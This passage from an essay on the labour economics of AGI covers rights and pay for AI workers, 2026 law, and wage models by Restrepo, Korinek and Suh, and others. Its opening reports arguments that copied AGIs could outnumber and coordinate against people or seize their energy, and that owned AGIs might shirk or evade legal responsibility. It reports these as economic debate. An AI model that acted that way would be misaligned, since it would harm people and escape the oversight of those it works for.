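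They accept that the plan fails if people have nothing to sell. An AGI short of chips might still hire people, who do not need chips to live, but one short of energy would do better to take the energy that people use. They also oppose giving AGIs a right to copy themselves, because the copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them. If Hanson is right, this limit on copying would also keep AGIs' pay up.

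The same two writers make an economic case in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which calls company-owned AGI a system of unfree labour. They predict that such AGIs would make less effort, invent less, end up in the wrong jobs and escape legal responsibility. Their evidence comes from human workers. They cite research which found that the end of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 per cent and GDP by nearly 18 per cent. They also note that unfree labour can be very profitable for owners while making everyone else poorer, so the profit motive would not necessarily lead owners to free their AGIs.

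This evidence may not carry over to AI. Serfs had families to feed and lives of their own, and worked less for a lord than for themselves. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers could in principle design AI agents that do not shirk and so need neither pay nor supervision. But they also say that nobody can be sure what goals an AI agent has learned. The economic case for paying AI workers is therefore strong only if they want something that their work does not give them.

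Giving AGIs property would also leave people with a smaller share of output. Salib and Goldstein reply that faster growth would eventually make up for it. If AGIs consumed half of all output, people would be better off once output was more than double what it would otherwise have been. If paying AGIs raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year, reaching that point would take 36 years, and many people alive at the start would not live to see it. If the AGIs' share rose to nine-tenths, it would take 120 years. Salib and Goldstein add that governments could tax rich AGIs as they tax rich people.

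Another objection is that no company would pay to develop an AGI that it could not own. One proposed response is to give developers a share of what the AGIs they create earn. That share would be a return on the developer's investment, so part of a free AGI's income would still go to capital.

### The law in 2026

In 2026, Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems as the property of the companies that create them. An AI cannot make a contract that a court would enforce in its favour, and its owner can take whatever it earns. In the United States, Idaho passed a law against granting personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole author of a picture.

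AI systems can still make deals for others. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The parties to the contract are the people or companies that use the programs.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold someone liable when an AI agent breaks an agreement. One is to require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This fits badly with existing law, which seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. The other is to make the agent a legal person that can sue and be sued. It would then need its own assets for a court to seize and an official record of its identity, which does not yet exist.

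The corporation is the precedent for making an AI a legal person, since it can own property and make contracts although it is not human. But shareholders own the corporation and are entitled to its profits. An AI that became a legal person could likewise still earn money for investors. To receive its own income, it would also need the right to withhold its earnings from whoever created it.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing American law may already allow something close to this. A person could set up a limited liability company whose rules require it to follow an AI's decisions, then leave it with no members. Many state laws dissolve a company that has no members, so the method might not survive a challenge in court. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes giving AI agents their own cryptographic wallets and having them trade through contracts that run automatically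 on a blockchain. An agent that alone knew the key to a wallet would control the money in it without having legal title to it, and a court could still order the agent's owner to hand over the money or shut the agent down.

### Function and title

Something is a worker because of what it does, and capital because somebody owns it and expects to earn from it, so the same thing can be both. Smith's ox was both, and an accounting firm's AI accountant would be too. Stiefenhofer describes an AGI that is "a worker and an owner". The law in 2026 does not allow this, but a change in the law could make an AI a worker that was nobody's capital.

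Marx would have objected to the first definition. For him, a wage worker is someone who is free to sell their capacity to work and must do so to live, so the word describes a relation between people. He wrote that a slave-owner buys his labourer "as he buys his horse", and he would have classed an AI accountant as machinery. Becker would have objected to the second definition, since he counted skills as capital although no one can own them separately from the person who has them. Growiec and his colleagues accept that ownership determines who is paid but think it does not help explain production.

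Salib and Goldstein would object to separating the two questions. They think an AGI owned by a company would work less hard and invent less than one that kept its pay, so ownership would change the work. It did for enslaved people, who worked different hours once they were free. Whether it would for AI depends on what goals its developers manage to give it.

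## Whether people's work stays necessary, and what then sets wages

The owner of an AI worker receives its pay. If AI could do every job, the cost of AI workers and the tasks they are relatively worst at would mainly determine whether employers still hired people, and at what wage.

### What comparative advantage promises

The usual argument that people will always have work comes from Ricardo's theory of trade. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. By the same argument, an AI that did everything better than people should still leave some tasks to them.

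Suppose an AI worker can draft 20 contracts or answer 10 customer calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 5 calls. The AI worker gives up two contracts for each call it answers, but the person gives up only a fifth of one, so the person should answer calls. At the rental price of $3.75 an hour from the earlier example, an AI worker can answer calls for 37.5 cents each, so a person who answers five earns at most $1.88 an hour. If there are few enough calls for people to handle them all, hourly pay could drop as low as 19 cents, which is what the person would earn by drafting a contract instead.

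Under the theory of comparative advantage, there is some wage at which hiring a person makes sense, but that wage could be too low to buy food, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Susskind makes the same point, as does *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post that is otherwise optimistic about pay. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that the theory also doesn't guarantee as many jobs as there are people who want them. Few people would answer calls for 19 cents an hour if they had any other income.

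The argument also assumes that AI workers' time is scarce, so a person's hour is worth paying for because it frees compute for other work. If that time were unlimited, AI workers could answer every call without drafting fewer contracts.

### From multiplying to adding

Restrepo builds a theory of wages on this idea. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute used for the same work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of a person's work. While machines cannot do a task at all, α is infinite. Once AGI exists, α is finite for every task, though it may be very large. Output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work, and doubling all of them doubles it. Compute grows without limit, while the number of people stays the same.

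Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at the same level, without becoming ever more expensive, while the rest of the economy grows. It might include crafts, hospitality, judging and, he suggests, academic economics.

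His main result is that compute eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people kept one kind to themselves, then as compute grew, the economy would have more and more of everything else but no more of that work. The price of that work would rise until it was worth using compute for it. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which requires only one of two trading partners to specialise, not both. A partner that is large enough makes both goods, and its costs set both prices.

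To see what happens to wages, suppose there are 100 people and output is Y = √(X₁X₂), so that both tasks are bottlenecks. Before AGI, compute can do only the first task, and one unit does as much of it as a person. With AGI, compute can also do the second task, but it takes four units to match a person.

| Units of compute | Output before AGI | Wage before AGI | Output with AGI | Wage with AGI | Labour share with AGI |
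|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2.00 | 500 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10.00 | 10,100 | 1.00 | 1% |

Before AGI, in the last three rows, compute does all of the first task and people do all of the second, so output is √(Q × L). Each makes the other more productive, so wages rise as compute grows. With AGI and at least 400 units of compute, output is Q/4 + L, so each person adds the same amount to output whether there are 1,600 units of compute or 40,000.

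The general version of this formula is

Y = A × (Q + compute-equivalent of all workers)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker's compute-equivalent is the compute it would take to replace them in the most compute-intensive task they can do, which is four units in the example. The wage is A times the compute-equivalent, here ¼ × 4 = 1. In the earlier example, the person who answers calls has a compute-equivalent of half an hour of an AI worker's time, which is why their pay cannot exceed half of $3.75.

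This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. If a potter earned more than the cost of the compute that could do the same work, somebody would use the compute instead. In the model, a supplementary task is done only by people if so many of them do it that their pay falls below the ceiling, which makes automation not worthwhile.

### The ceiling in dollars

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, expresses a similar ceiling in money. The highest hourly wage an employer will pay for a task that AI can do is λ × k × r, where r is the hourly rent of a chip, k is the number of chip-hours needed for an hour of AI work, and λ is the number of hours of AI work equivalent to one hour of human work. If renting an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs $2 an hour and both k and λ are 1, the ceiling is $2 an hour. In Zhu's other cases, the ceiling ranges from 5 cents to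 $10 an hour.

These figures are rough because Zhu assumes k instead of measuring it, and they apply only to tasks that AI can do without help. If a paralegal still earns much more than $10 an hour, either AI cannot yet do the whole job or the employer has been slow to switch.

Zhu's conclusion about what sets the wage is more reliable than the figures. Where people and AI workers do the same task side by side, a shortage of paralegals no longer raises paralegals' pay, because employers can rent more chips at the going price. A shortage of chips does raise it, because if chip rents double, so does the ceiling on their pay. Office workers' pay could therefore come to depend on the output of chip factories and power stations.

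### How far labour's share could fall

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can be no larger than people's share of all compute, where each person counts as the compute needed to replace them. Suppose there are 4 billion workers and replacing each one takes 10^16 operations per second, the low end of the range Restrepo cites for the human brain. Together they count as 4 × 10^25 operations per second. Labour's share is at most 50 per cent when the world's machines reach that capacity, and at most about 1 per cent when they reach a hundred times as much.

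This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much compute an average person's job would take, and it need not be close to what the brain uses. Restrepo puts existing capacity at 10^21 operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023. From there, compute would have to double about fifteen times to reach the 50 per cent point. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much compute, total compute would have to double about 22 times. Even a very large error in the estimate of compute per worker would therefore only delay the decline, as long as compute kept growing.

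### Objections to the model

Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as in an economy without compute. If they were lower, some workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI, and in a competitive economy they would already have done so. In the two-task example, people earn 0.50 without compute and 1.00 with AGI.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this is the wrong comparison for workers today, who already benefit from partial automation. The example supports them. If AGI arrives when there are 1,600 units of compute, the wage immediately drops from 2.00 to 1.00. If the knowledge arrives earlier, when there are only 400 units, the wage does not fall, but it never reaches 2.00. Restrepo describes both kinds of transition. When compute is the constraint, total wages rise gradually to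 their final level. When knowledge is the constraint, workers suffer a sudden loss once AI learns to do their last protected task, while those whose tasks are still out of reach may earn a large premium for a time.

Some work may be impossible to replace with any amount of compute. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. That assumption seems more plausible for therapy than for sport. But Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that growth would not depend on replacing athletes, because output could keep growing if AI did enough of the other tasks.

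They also doubt that compute will keep growing fast enough. The yearly improvement in processor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. If compute eventually stopped growing, labour's share would settle above zero. However, these figures are old and do not cover specialised AI chips, which Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate became about 27 per cent cheaper each year until 2024. A slowdown is possible, but the processor data are weak evidence that it has begun for AI.

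### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages change on the way to full automation. They divide work into very small tasks, which machines learn in order, starting with those that need the least compute. The tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Capital, which includes compute, does an automated task exactly as well as people do.

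Wages can collapse while there are still tasks that no machine can do. Suppose there are ten units of capital for each worker. When half the tasks are automated, capital is spread over one half and people over the other. Each automated task then has ten times as much capital as each remaining task has labour, so labour is scarce and well paid. Automating more tasks spreads capital more thinly and crowds people into fewer tasks. When 10/11 of tasks (about 91 per cent) are automated, capital and labour are equally plentiful, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this much capital, wages begin to plunge when about 83 per cent of tasks are automated and drop by about 85 per cent.

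Saving can delay the collapse. With 100 units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until 99 per cent of tasks are automated. Wages thus depend on whether investors add capital faster than machines learn new tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
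| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at first, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

With the model's parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.40 and falls to 0.50 in both AGI scenarios. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario.

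If there are always harder tasks left to automate, faster automation can raise wage growth up to a point. The same values imply that wages grow fastest, at 18 per cent a year, when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. When machines take over 12 per cent, wage growth falls to 12 per cent a year. When they take over more than 18 per cent, saving cannot keep up with automation and the wage ends at 0.50. A government could hold automation to the speed that is best for wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have produced.

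In Korinek and Suh's model, the final wage is exactly what workers would earn if there were no capital at all, while in Restrepo's it is usually higher. Korinek and Suh assume that machines are equally good substitutes for people in every task, so with full automation people have no comparative advantage. In Restrepo's model, some tasks need more compute than others, and people gain by specialising in those. In the two-task example, the wage with AGI is 1.00 because the second task takes four times as much compute as the first. If better algorithms made the two tasks equally easy for machines, the wage would be 0.50, the same as without compute. In both models, pay may fall sharply from its level under partial automation, but it need not fall below its level without machines.

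Both results leave out technical progress. If AI also does research, each unit of compute and each worker can produce more every year. Restrepo finds that in this case wages rise with technology, even though labour's share still tends to zero. Korinek and Suh find that automated research can make wages grow again after a collapse.

### Land and energy

Workers who set up a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of AI workers for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if such resources are scarce. He expects AGI to help increase their supply, and shows that total income from wages and land would rise either way, though this would only help workers who owned land.

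Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, whose owners receive a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. Because the resource can't grow along with capital, returns on new capital fall, and investors stop adding enough of it to keep labour scarce.

In their equations, the fall in wages also depends heavily on what workers want to buy. Once people and machines are interchangeable, a thousandfold increase in their combined supply halves the wage measured in overall output, but cuts the amount of land it can rent to a thousandth. Workers could still afford plenty of things that need little land, but might struggle to pay for food or housing.

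Barnett bases a prediction on this kind of scarcity. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the population shrinks until they recover. AI workers need energy but no food, so competition could hold wages below what keeps a person alive. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that this happens within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people might still live well on dividends or government payments.

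Barnett argues that technical progress cannot offset scarcity forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the distant future but gives no reason to expect progress to run out this century. In the shorter term, he worries that AI workers could multiply much faster than factories and railways.

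### Why pay can rise while labour's share falls

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, has a production function that shows when a shortage of factories would lower wages. As in Edhan and Hellman's model, people and AI workers belong to one group, and physical capital is separate. It earns about a third of income. A simplified version is

Y = K^(1/3) × M^(2/3), with M = [½L^ρ + ½N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

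where K is physical capital, L is people's work, N is AI work, and the elasticity of substitution between people and AI workers is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows what happens when AI work increases tenfold while K and L stay at 1. At the start, the wage is 100 and labour's share is 33 per cent.

| Elasticity between people and AI workers | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 271 | 61% |
| 1 | 215 | 33% |
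| 2 | 128 | 16% |
| 3 | 100 | 12% |
| 5 | 81 | 9% |
| Infinite | 57 | 6% |

Labour's share falls if the elasticity is above 1, but the wage falls only if it is above 3. Adding AI workers increases the output of the whole group, which makes people more valuable as long as people and AI workers are not too similar, but it also leaves less physical capital for each worker, human or AI. In this function the wage is proportional to K^(1/3) × M^(2/3 − ρ), so the second effect is stronger once ρ exceeds ⅔, which is an elasticity of 3. In general, the threshold for the wage is 1 divided by physical capital's share of income.

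Between the two thresholds, workers become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Stiefenhofer's function has no threshold for the wage because all four inputs are in one group.

Yango uses an elasticity of 2 and considers values above 3 implausible, based on estimates for ordinary capital. That may be reasonable for AI that still needs people's help, but an AGI could by definition do everything a person does, which suggests a much higher elasticity. The wage then depends on whether physical capital keeps pace. In the last row of the table, 5.5 times as many buildings and machines would bring the wage back to 100.

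### Demand for work because a person does it

None of these models makes much allowance for buyers who care whether a person did the work. Many people would rather watch two grandmasters play chess than two computers, although computers play better. Susskind also expects people to want human judgement in moral decisions, such as sentencing a criminal. If buyers will accept only a person, no amount of compute can substitute for one, and the ceiling on wages disappears for that work.

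The economist Alex Imas thinks this demand could support a large part of the economy. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people will remain scarce in what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value is that a human was involved. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods in this sector. As AI makes other things cheaper, people have more to spend on these. A similar change happened in farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today, because people spent their growing incomes on other things.

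In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that they were told were made with or without AI. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. This suggests that AI makes a work seem less exclusive. The experiment does not show that a patient would pay extra for a human nurse if an AI nurse were just as good.

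Imas claims only that labour's share will not shrink to zero; it may still fall. Pay can rise even if it does. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000, while the share of income spent on relational work falls from 10 to 4 per cent. The people who do this work then earn 40 in total instead of 10. Their average pay rises unless their number at least quadruples, which it might if other jobs disappear.

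In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor households today is misleading. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent more on human services than the poor. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of income they spend on human performers is close to zero. Trammell argues that this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy, and that AI would speed this up.

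This is a serious problem for Imas's forecast, though performers are only a small part of his relational sector. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But most of these people also do practical work that machines cannot yet do, such as lifting patients or cooking meals. Until machines can do that work too, there is no good way to tell how much of these workers' pay is for being human.

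### AI as a tool or as a worker

Governments could try to keep people's work necessary by allowing AI to assist workers but not replace them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what this would cost in growth. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never works alone. In "Agent World", it can replace any worker or researcher, and output is

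Y = K^0.35 × [A(L + ωN)]^0.65

where A is the level of technology, N is the number of AI workers and ω is the number of people each one can replace, between 1 and 10. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Without further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
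| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, output in Agent World is on average about 3.6 times that in Tool World. The gap depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of compute can run, which Sytsma calls highly speculative. In about 2 per cent of simulations, Tool World grows faster because AI workers are too few and too inefficient. The model assumes that AI is safe and that replacing workers causes no disruption, so it probably overstates how much output is lost by limiting AI to a tool.

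Sytsma counts AI workers as labour, while Korinek and Suh count them as capital, although in both models their number grows through investment. Under Sytsma's definition, labour receives 65 per cent of income in both worlds, but in Agent World people share that income with AI workers in proportion to the work each does. If AI workers did nine times as much work as people, people would receive 6.5 per cent of income.

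Sytsma does not estimate wages, but the equation allows a rough comparison. With output 3.6 times as large and AI workers doing nine times as much work as people, people in Agent World would earn 36 per cent of what they would earn in Tool World. They would earn more than in Tool World only if AI workers did less than about 2.6 times as much work as people.

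## What changes in the theory of labour markets

In Sytsma's Agent World, a firm that wants more workers can buy them. The workers in economics textbooks get tired, value time off, can quit, and take about twenty years to reach adulthood. Many standard results depend on these facts, which economists rarely state because they have been true of every worker so far. Some of these results fail for AI workers, and others hold if the AI worker is treated as a rented machine. Most still apply to people who have jobs, though those people often have less bargaining power.

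### Labour supply

In the standard theory, people weigh pay against leisure. Each has a reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they will take a job. When pay rises, people give up more money for each hour off, so they want to work more, but they are also richer, so they want more time off. The weavers who reportedly worked four days a week in their best years chose the time off. Because the two effects partly cancel, total hours respond weakly to pay, and the number of people hardly responds at all. When demand for labour rises, the main effect is therefore higher wages.

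An AI worker has no reservation wage, but its owner has a minimum price, which was the 90 cents an hour for power and repairs in the earlier example. A shortage could push the price far above the full cost of $3.75 until investors added machines, and a glut could push it down to a dollar until they stopped replacing them. The price of AI work would probably swing more from month to month than wages do, but respond less to a lasting rise in demand.

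The supply of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) is growing very quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Li estimated that the number of agents the world's AI chips could run rose by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. The chips' raw computing power rose by a factor of only 2.6, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better at this work. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

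The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that American employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, or 3.5 per cent in ten years. At that rate, employment would take about 450 years to grow by a factor of 4.6. The projection assumes full employment and technical progress at its historical pace, so it is a better guide to how many people will be available to work than to how AI will affect their jobs. Compared with a 4.6-fold increase, the differences between countries are small. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports an International Labour Organization projection that employment will grow by 3.1 per cent in low-income countries and 0.5 per cent in upper-middle-income ones.

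Capacity measures how much AI work the chips could do, not the quality of that work or the demand for it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many chips manufacturers could make with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. If the chips ran the best models day and night, they could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If a fifth of that capacity earned revenue at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue is on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that fifth for $1 trillion, developers would have to cut prices to between 19 and 38 per cent of today's. Li and Bye accept that there could be a glut.

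Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns instead of a shortage that would raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller ones. Both forecasts are reasonable because computing capacity takes years to build but costs little to run once built.

The theory of investment still applies here. If the interest rate in the earlier example rose from 8 to 12 per cent, an hour of AI work would cost $4.05 instead of $3.75, so a central bank could affect the supply of AI accountants. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that a 1 per cent rise in the cost of AI reduces its supply by half a per cent. On that assumption, the 8 per cent rise in cost in this example would reduce supply by about 4 per cent. The assumed response comes from studies of ordinary investment, and nobody has yet measured it for AI.

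People would still choose between pay and leisure, but with different amounts of other income. If competition from AI held the wage for a job at $10 an hour, a person with $30,000 a year in dividends could refuse the job. Someone with no savings might have to take it and work longer hours to pay the same rent, which would increase the supply of labour just as demand for it fell.

### Skills and training

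Becker's theory treats education as an investment. Suppose a degree costs a student $160,000, including lost earnings, and adds $16,000 a year to their pay. Over a forty-year career, the return is almost 10 per cent a year. The extra pay lasts because every competitor must complete the same training, and because a graduate can sell only their own time.

A developer can sell a trained model outright or copy it, and copying spreads the cost of training over more hours of work. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train an accountant, who then works 80,000 hours over a career. Ignoring interest, training costs $1.25 per hour worked, however many accountants there are. If a developer spends $1 billion teaching a model accountancy, training costs $10 per hour if the copies work 100 million hours in total and one cent per hour if they work 100 billion. Training the model costs less per hour than training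 people once the copies work more than 800 million hours, or 10,000 careers. People might therefore keep doing work that needs rare skills for longer, although a general model that learns many trades at once would spread the cost over all of them.

A student's return on a degree depends heavily on when the competition arrives. If the graduate's extra pay disappeared after twenty years, the return would still be 7.8 per cent. With fifteen years of extra pay it would be 5.6 per cent, and with ten the degree would only just pay back its cost. Someone choosing a degree in 2026 therefore has to guess what AI will be able to do by about 2040, but its abilities in 2060 hardly matter to the decision.

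The theory also explains who pays for training. An employer will not pay for general skills, which are useful in any firm, because the worker could take them to a rival. Trainees pay instead, by accepting low wages while they learn. A firm that trains a model does not face this problem, because the model cannot resign, but a rival that obtained a copy of the model would have the whole skill at once.

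Becker's reasoning still applies to human trainees, and it suggests that entry-level jobs are especially vulnerable. A law firm might pay a junior $50,000 a year for two years. The junior does routine work worth $45,000 a year and takes up $10,000 a year of the partners' time, so training costs the firm $30,000 in total. Over the next four years, the trained lawyer earns the firm a total of $40,000 more than it pays them, which more than covers the cost of training. If AI can do the same routine work for $10,000 a year, the junior's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the cost of training rises to $100,000. The firm then stops hiring juniors unless they will work for $20,000 a year or less, even if no AI can replace a partner.

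Each firm can hope to hire lawyers that other firms have trained, but if no firm trains any, experienced lawyers will be scarce in ten years. The prospect of high pay later might persuade juniors to accept $20,000 now, provided they have parents or lenders who will support them. They would also have to believe that AI will not be able to do a partner's job by then.

*Training for Obsolescence* (2025) models a skill that AI makes easier to teach while also lowering its wage. A school that considered only the easier teaching would mistakenly train more people in the skill just as employers needed fewer. The model assumes the fall in the wage rather than deriving it.

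Until recently, economists mostly expected technology to favour educated workers, because computers took over routine work and made professionals more productive. The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, argues that AI makes cognitive skill less scarce and often helps weaker workers most. Leigh also cites Acemoglu's warning that inequality can still rise, because displaced workers compete for other jobs and owners' income grows.

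The lecture also describes one reason people's remaining skills might become more valuable. In a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, the qualities of different tasks multiply, and workers put the time that AI saves into the tasks they still do. Suppose a consultant spends four hours on research and four on writing, each hour adds one unit of quality, and the report is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If an AI does the writing just as well, the consultant can spend all eight hours on research, and the report is worth 8 × 4 = 32.

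Leigh suggests that judgement and the willingness to take responsibility may become the scarce skills. This is plausible while AI still makes mistakes that experienced people notice. The claim is less convincing for an AGI, which by definition could exercise judgement too. Responsibility might stay scarce for longer, because a court can punish a person who approves a bad audit.

### Finding a job

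In the simplest model of a labour market, anyone willing to work at the going wage finds a job at once. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won a Nobel Prize in 2010 for theories of what happens when finding a job takes time. Employers and workers have to search for each other, and neither can tell in advance how good a match will be, so vacancies and unemployment exist at the same time.

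Most of this does not apply to AI workers. An employer who has tried one copy of a model knows what the next will be like and can have a thousand the same day. The employer still has to choose between models, as with any software. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a successful agent, unlike a human worker, can hold many jobs at once, so the one with the best reputation could come to dominate a market.

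Finding a job may become harder for people. Leigh expects job-hunters' AI agents to flood employers with applications, because applying takes almost no effort. He expects employers to respond with AI interviewers. Employers can also learn less from a polished application than they used to, and less from a degree, since students can now produce good essays without understanding them.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) adds AI workers to a simulated market with search frictions. The result depends mainly on the elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which a firm's sales rise when its price falls by 1 per cent:

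| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

In a small artificial economy, AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. Firms grow and put AI workers into new positions when customers respond strongly to lower prices, but use them in place of people when the response is weak. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, about 22 fewer people have jobs, 13 because firms hire less and 9 because of layoffs. Firms also dismiss about 22 people in each run, but most of them find work again, so this figure matches the fall in employment only by coincidence. A government that counted only layoffs would miss more than half of the displacement. The direction of these results is more reliable than the numbers.

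### Wages, unions and strikes

Search also gives workers and employers something to bargain over, since both lose if they have to start again. How they divide the gain from a deal depends on their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without one. Suppose an employee would produce $60 an hour for an employer who would otherwise earn nothing from the job, and she could earn $20 an hour from casual work while they bargain. They gain $40 an hour by agreeing. If they split that equally, her wage is $40 an hour, which is her $20 fallback plus half the gain.

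An AI that can do the same work improves the employer's fallback. How much this matters depends on whether the employer can use it during the dispute or has to replace her for good:

| Hourly cost of the AI | Employer's hourly profit with the AI | Her wage if the AI can fill in during the dispute | Her wage if the employer can only switch for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | $0 | $40 | $40 |
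| $50 | $10 | $35 | $40 |
| $30 | $30 | $25 | $30 |
| $20 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| $3.75 | $56.25 | No job | No job |

The last column follows from a result in bargaining theory that a threat to leave for good changes the deal only if the party making it would do better by leaving. A firm therefore can't lower the pay of a worker who earns $40 by threatening to replace her with an AI that costs $50. But firms can rent AI by the hour and stop when they like, which they couldn't do with a power loom. The third column is therefore often the better description. In that column, the worker's pay falls even though the AI costs more than she does and never takes her job.

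A full replacement may still be some way off. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the report's standard for an employee on real work tasks. But a poor substitute can still lower wages. If an AI could fill in for the employee in the example and produce $30 an hour at a cost of $5, the employer's fallback would be $25 and her wage would be $27.50.

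Many employers also have some power to set wages without bargaining, because most workers do not leave over a small pay cut. If a 1 per cent cut would eventually lose a firm 4 per cent of its staff, the firm maximises profit by paying workers four-fifths of their marginal product. It could profit from another worker at that wage, but to attract one it would have to pay everyone more. A minimum wage can then raise pay without reducing employment.

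Once the firm can rent any number of AI workers at $30 an hour, that price becomes the ceiling on people's wages. With the same power over wages, the firm would pay people only $24. A minimum wage between $24 and $30 would still help them. If the minimum were above $30, the firm would replace everyone who did that work with AI, whereas in the usual theory a minimum wage that is a little too high eliminates only some jobs. To set a safe minimum, governments would have to know the falling price of AI fairly precisely.

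Unions raise pay by bargaining for everyone at once, and a strike works because output stops. If AI workers can keep most of the business running, a strike costs the employer less while the strikers lose as much pay as before. Marshall used plasterers on a building site to explain when a group of workers has the most power. Nobody can finish the house without them, and their pay is a small part of its cost, so the builder would rather pay them more than wait. AI could put a few people in this position. Suppose a port automates everything except the work of ten safety inspectors, whom the law requires. The ten could stop the port, at least until it persuaded the government to change the law.

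Bargaining theory still applies when a firm rents AI, but the firm now bargains with the AI's supplier instead of with workers. If a firm has dismissed its accountants and depends on one developer's model, its options when the developer raises the price are to switch to another model or hire people again. If it can do neither quickly, the developer can charge well above $3.75, perhaps close to what the accountants used to earn. How much of the saving the firm keeps would depend more on competition between developers than on any union.

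### Effort and obedience

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz explained why employers who cannot watch everyone all the time might pay more than they need to fill a job. Suppose working hard costs an employee the equivalent of $20 a day, the employer catches a shirker one day in ten, and someone who loses this job takes 20 days to find another. To deter shirking, dismissal has to cost the employee at least $200, so each day in the job must be worth at least $10 more than a day without one. Economists call pay set this way an efficiency wage. When all firms pay it, wages are too high for everyone to find work, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal unpleasant.

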